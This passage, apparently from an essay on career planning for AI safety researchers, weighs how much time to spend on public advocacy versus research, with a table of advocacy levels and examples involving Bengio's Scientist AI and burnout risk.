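If Bengio is right about the promise of Scientist AI, an hour of his research is now worth far more than it was in 2023, and he should do less advocacy than he otherwise would. Critics think Scientist AI may work less well in practice than in theory, or may arrive too late. Bengio also became more optimistic in public after years of alarm, so an advocate can change position and stay in the debate.

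### Choosing an amount

Depending on their circumstances, a researcher could reasonably choose any of these:

| Amount of advocacy | Time | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| None, beyond honest answers when asked | A few hours a year | Research is going well and few others could do it; no audience; colleagues already speak |
| Occasional | An hour or two a week, or a few full weeks a year | A new result to explain, or an audience nobody else reaches |
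| Regular | About 5 to 10 hours a week | Journalists and legislators already call; the research can survive interruptions |
| Full-time | The whole week | Research has stalled or others could do it as well; proven skill as a communicator; an organisation to provide support |

Most researchers probably belong in the first two rows, because most have no audience and have spent years learning to do research. Someone unsure whether they are good at advocacy can give a few talks and survey the audience before and after, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard. This takes a few days, whereas a researcher who leaves research for two years may struggle to catch up with the field.

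Doing advocacy in blocks can also help. If the well-known scientist in the example works 46 weeks a year, 6¼ hours of advocacy a week adds up to about seven full weeks. If she did it all in those weeks, she wouldn't have to spend ten hours in each of them on keeping up, and would gain about 72 hours of useful research a year. Her research might suffer a little when she came back, and she couldn't postpone interviews about news such as a resignation. But talks, articles and meetings with legislators are usually easy to schedule.

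However researchers split their time, advocacy should replace other work rather than be added to a full week. Someone who adds six hours of interviews to a 40-hour week gains 276 hours over a 46-week year, but loses all of them if exhaustion then keeps them off work for seven weeks. Burnout is common enough in this field to make that a realistic danger. A researcher who dreads public speaking should also count the hours they spend worrying beforehand, which may mean a half-hour interview takes up most of a day.
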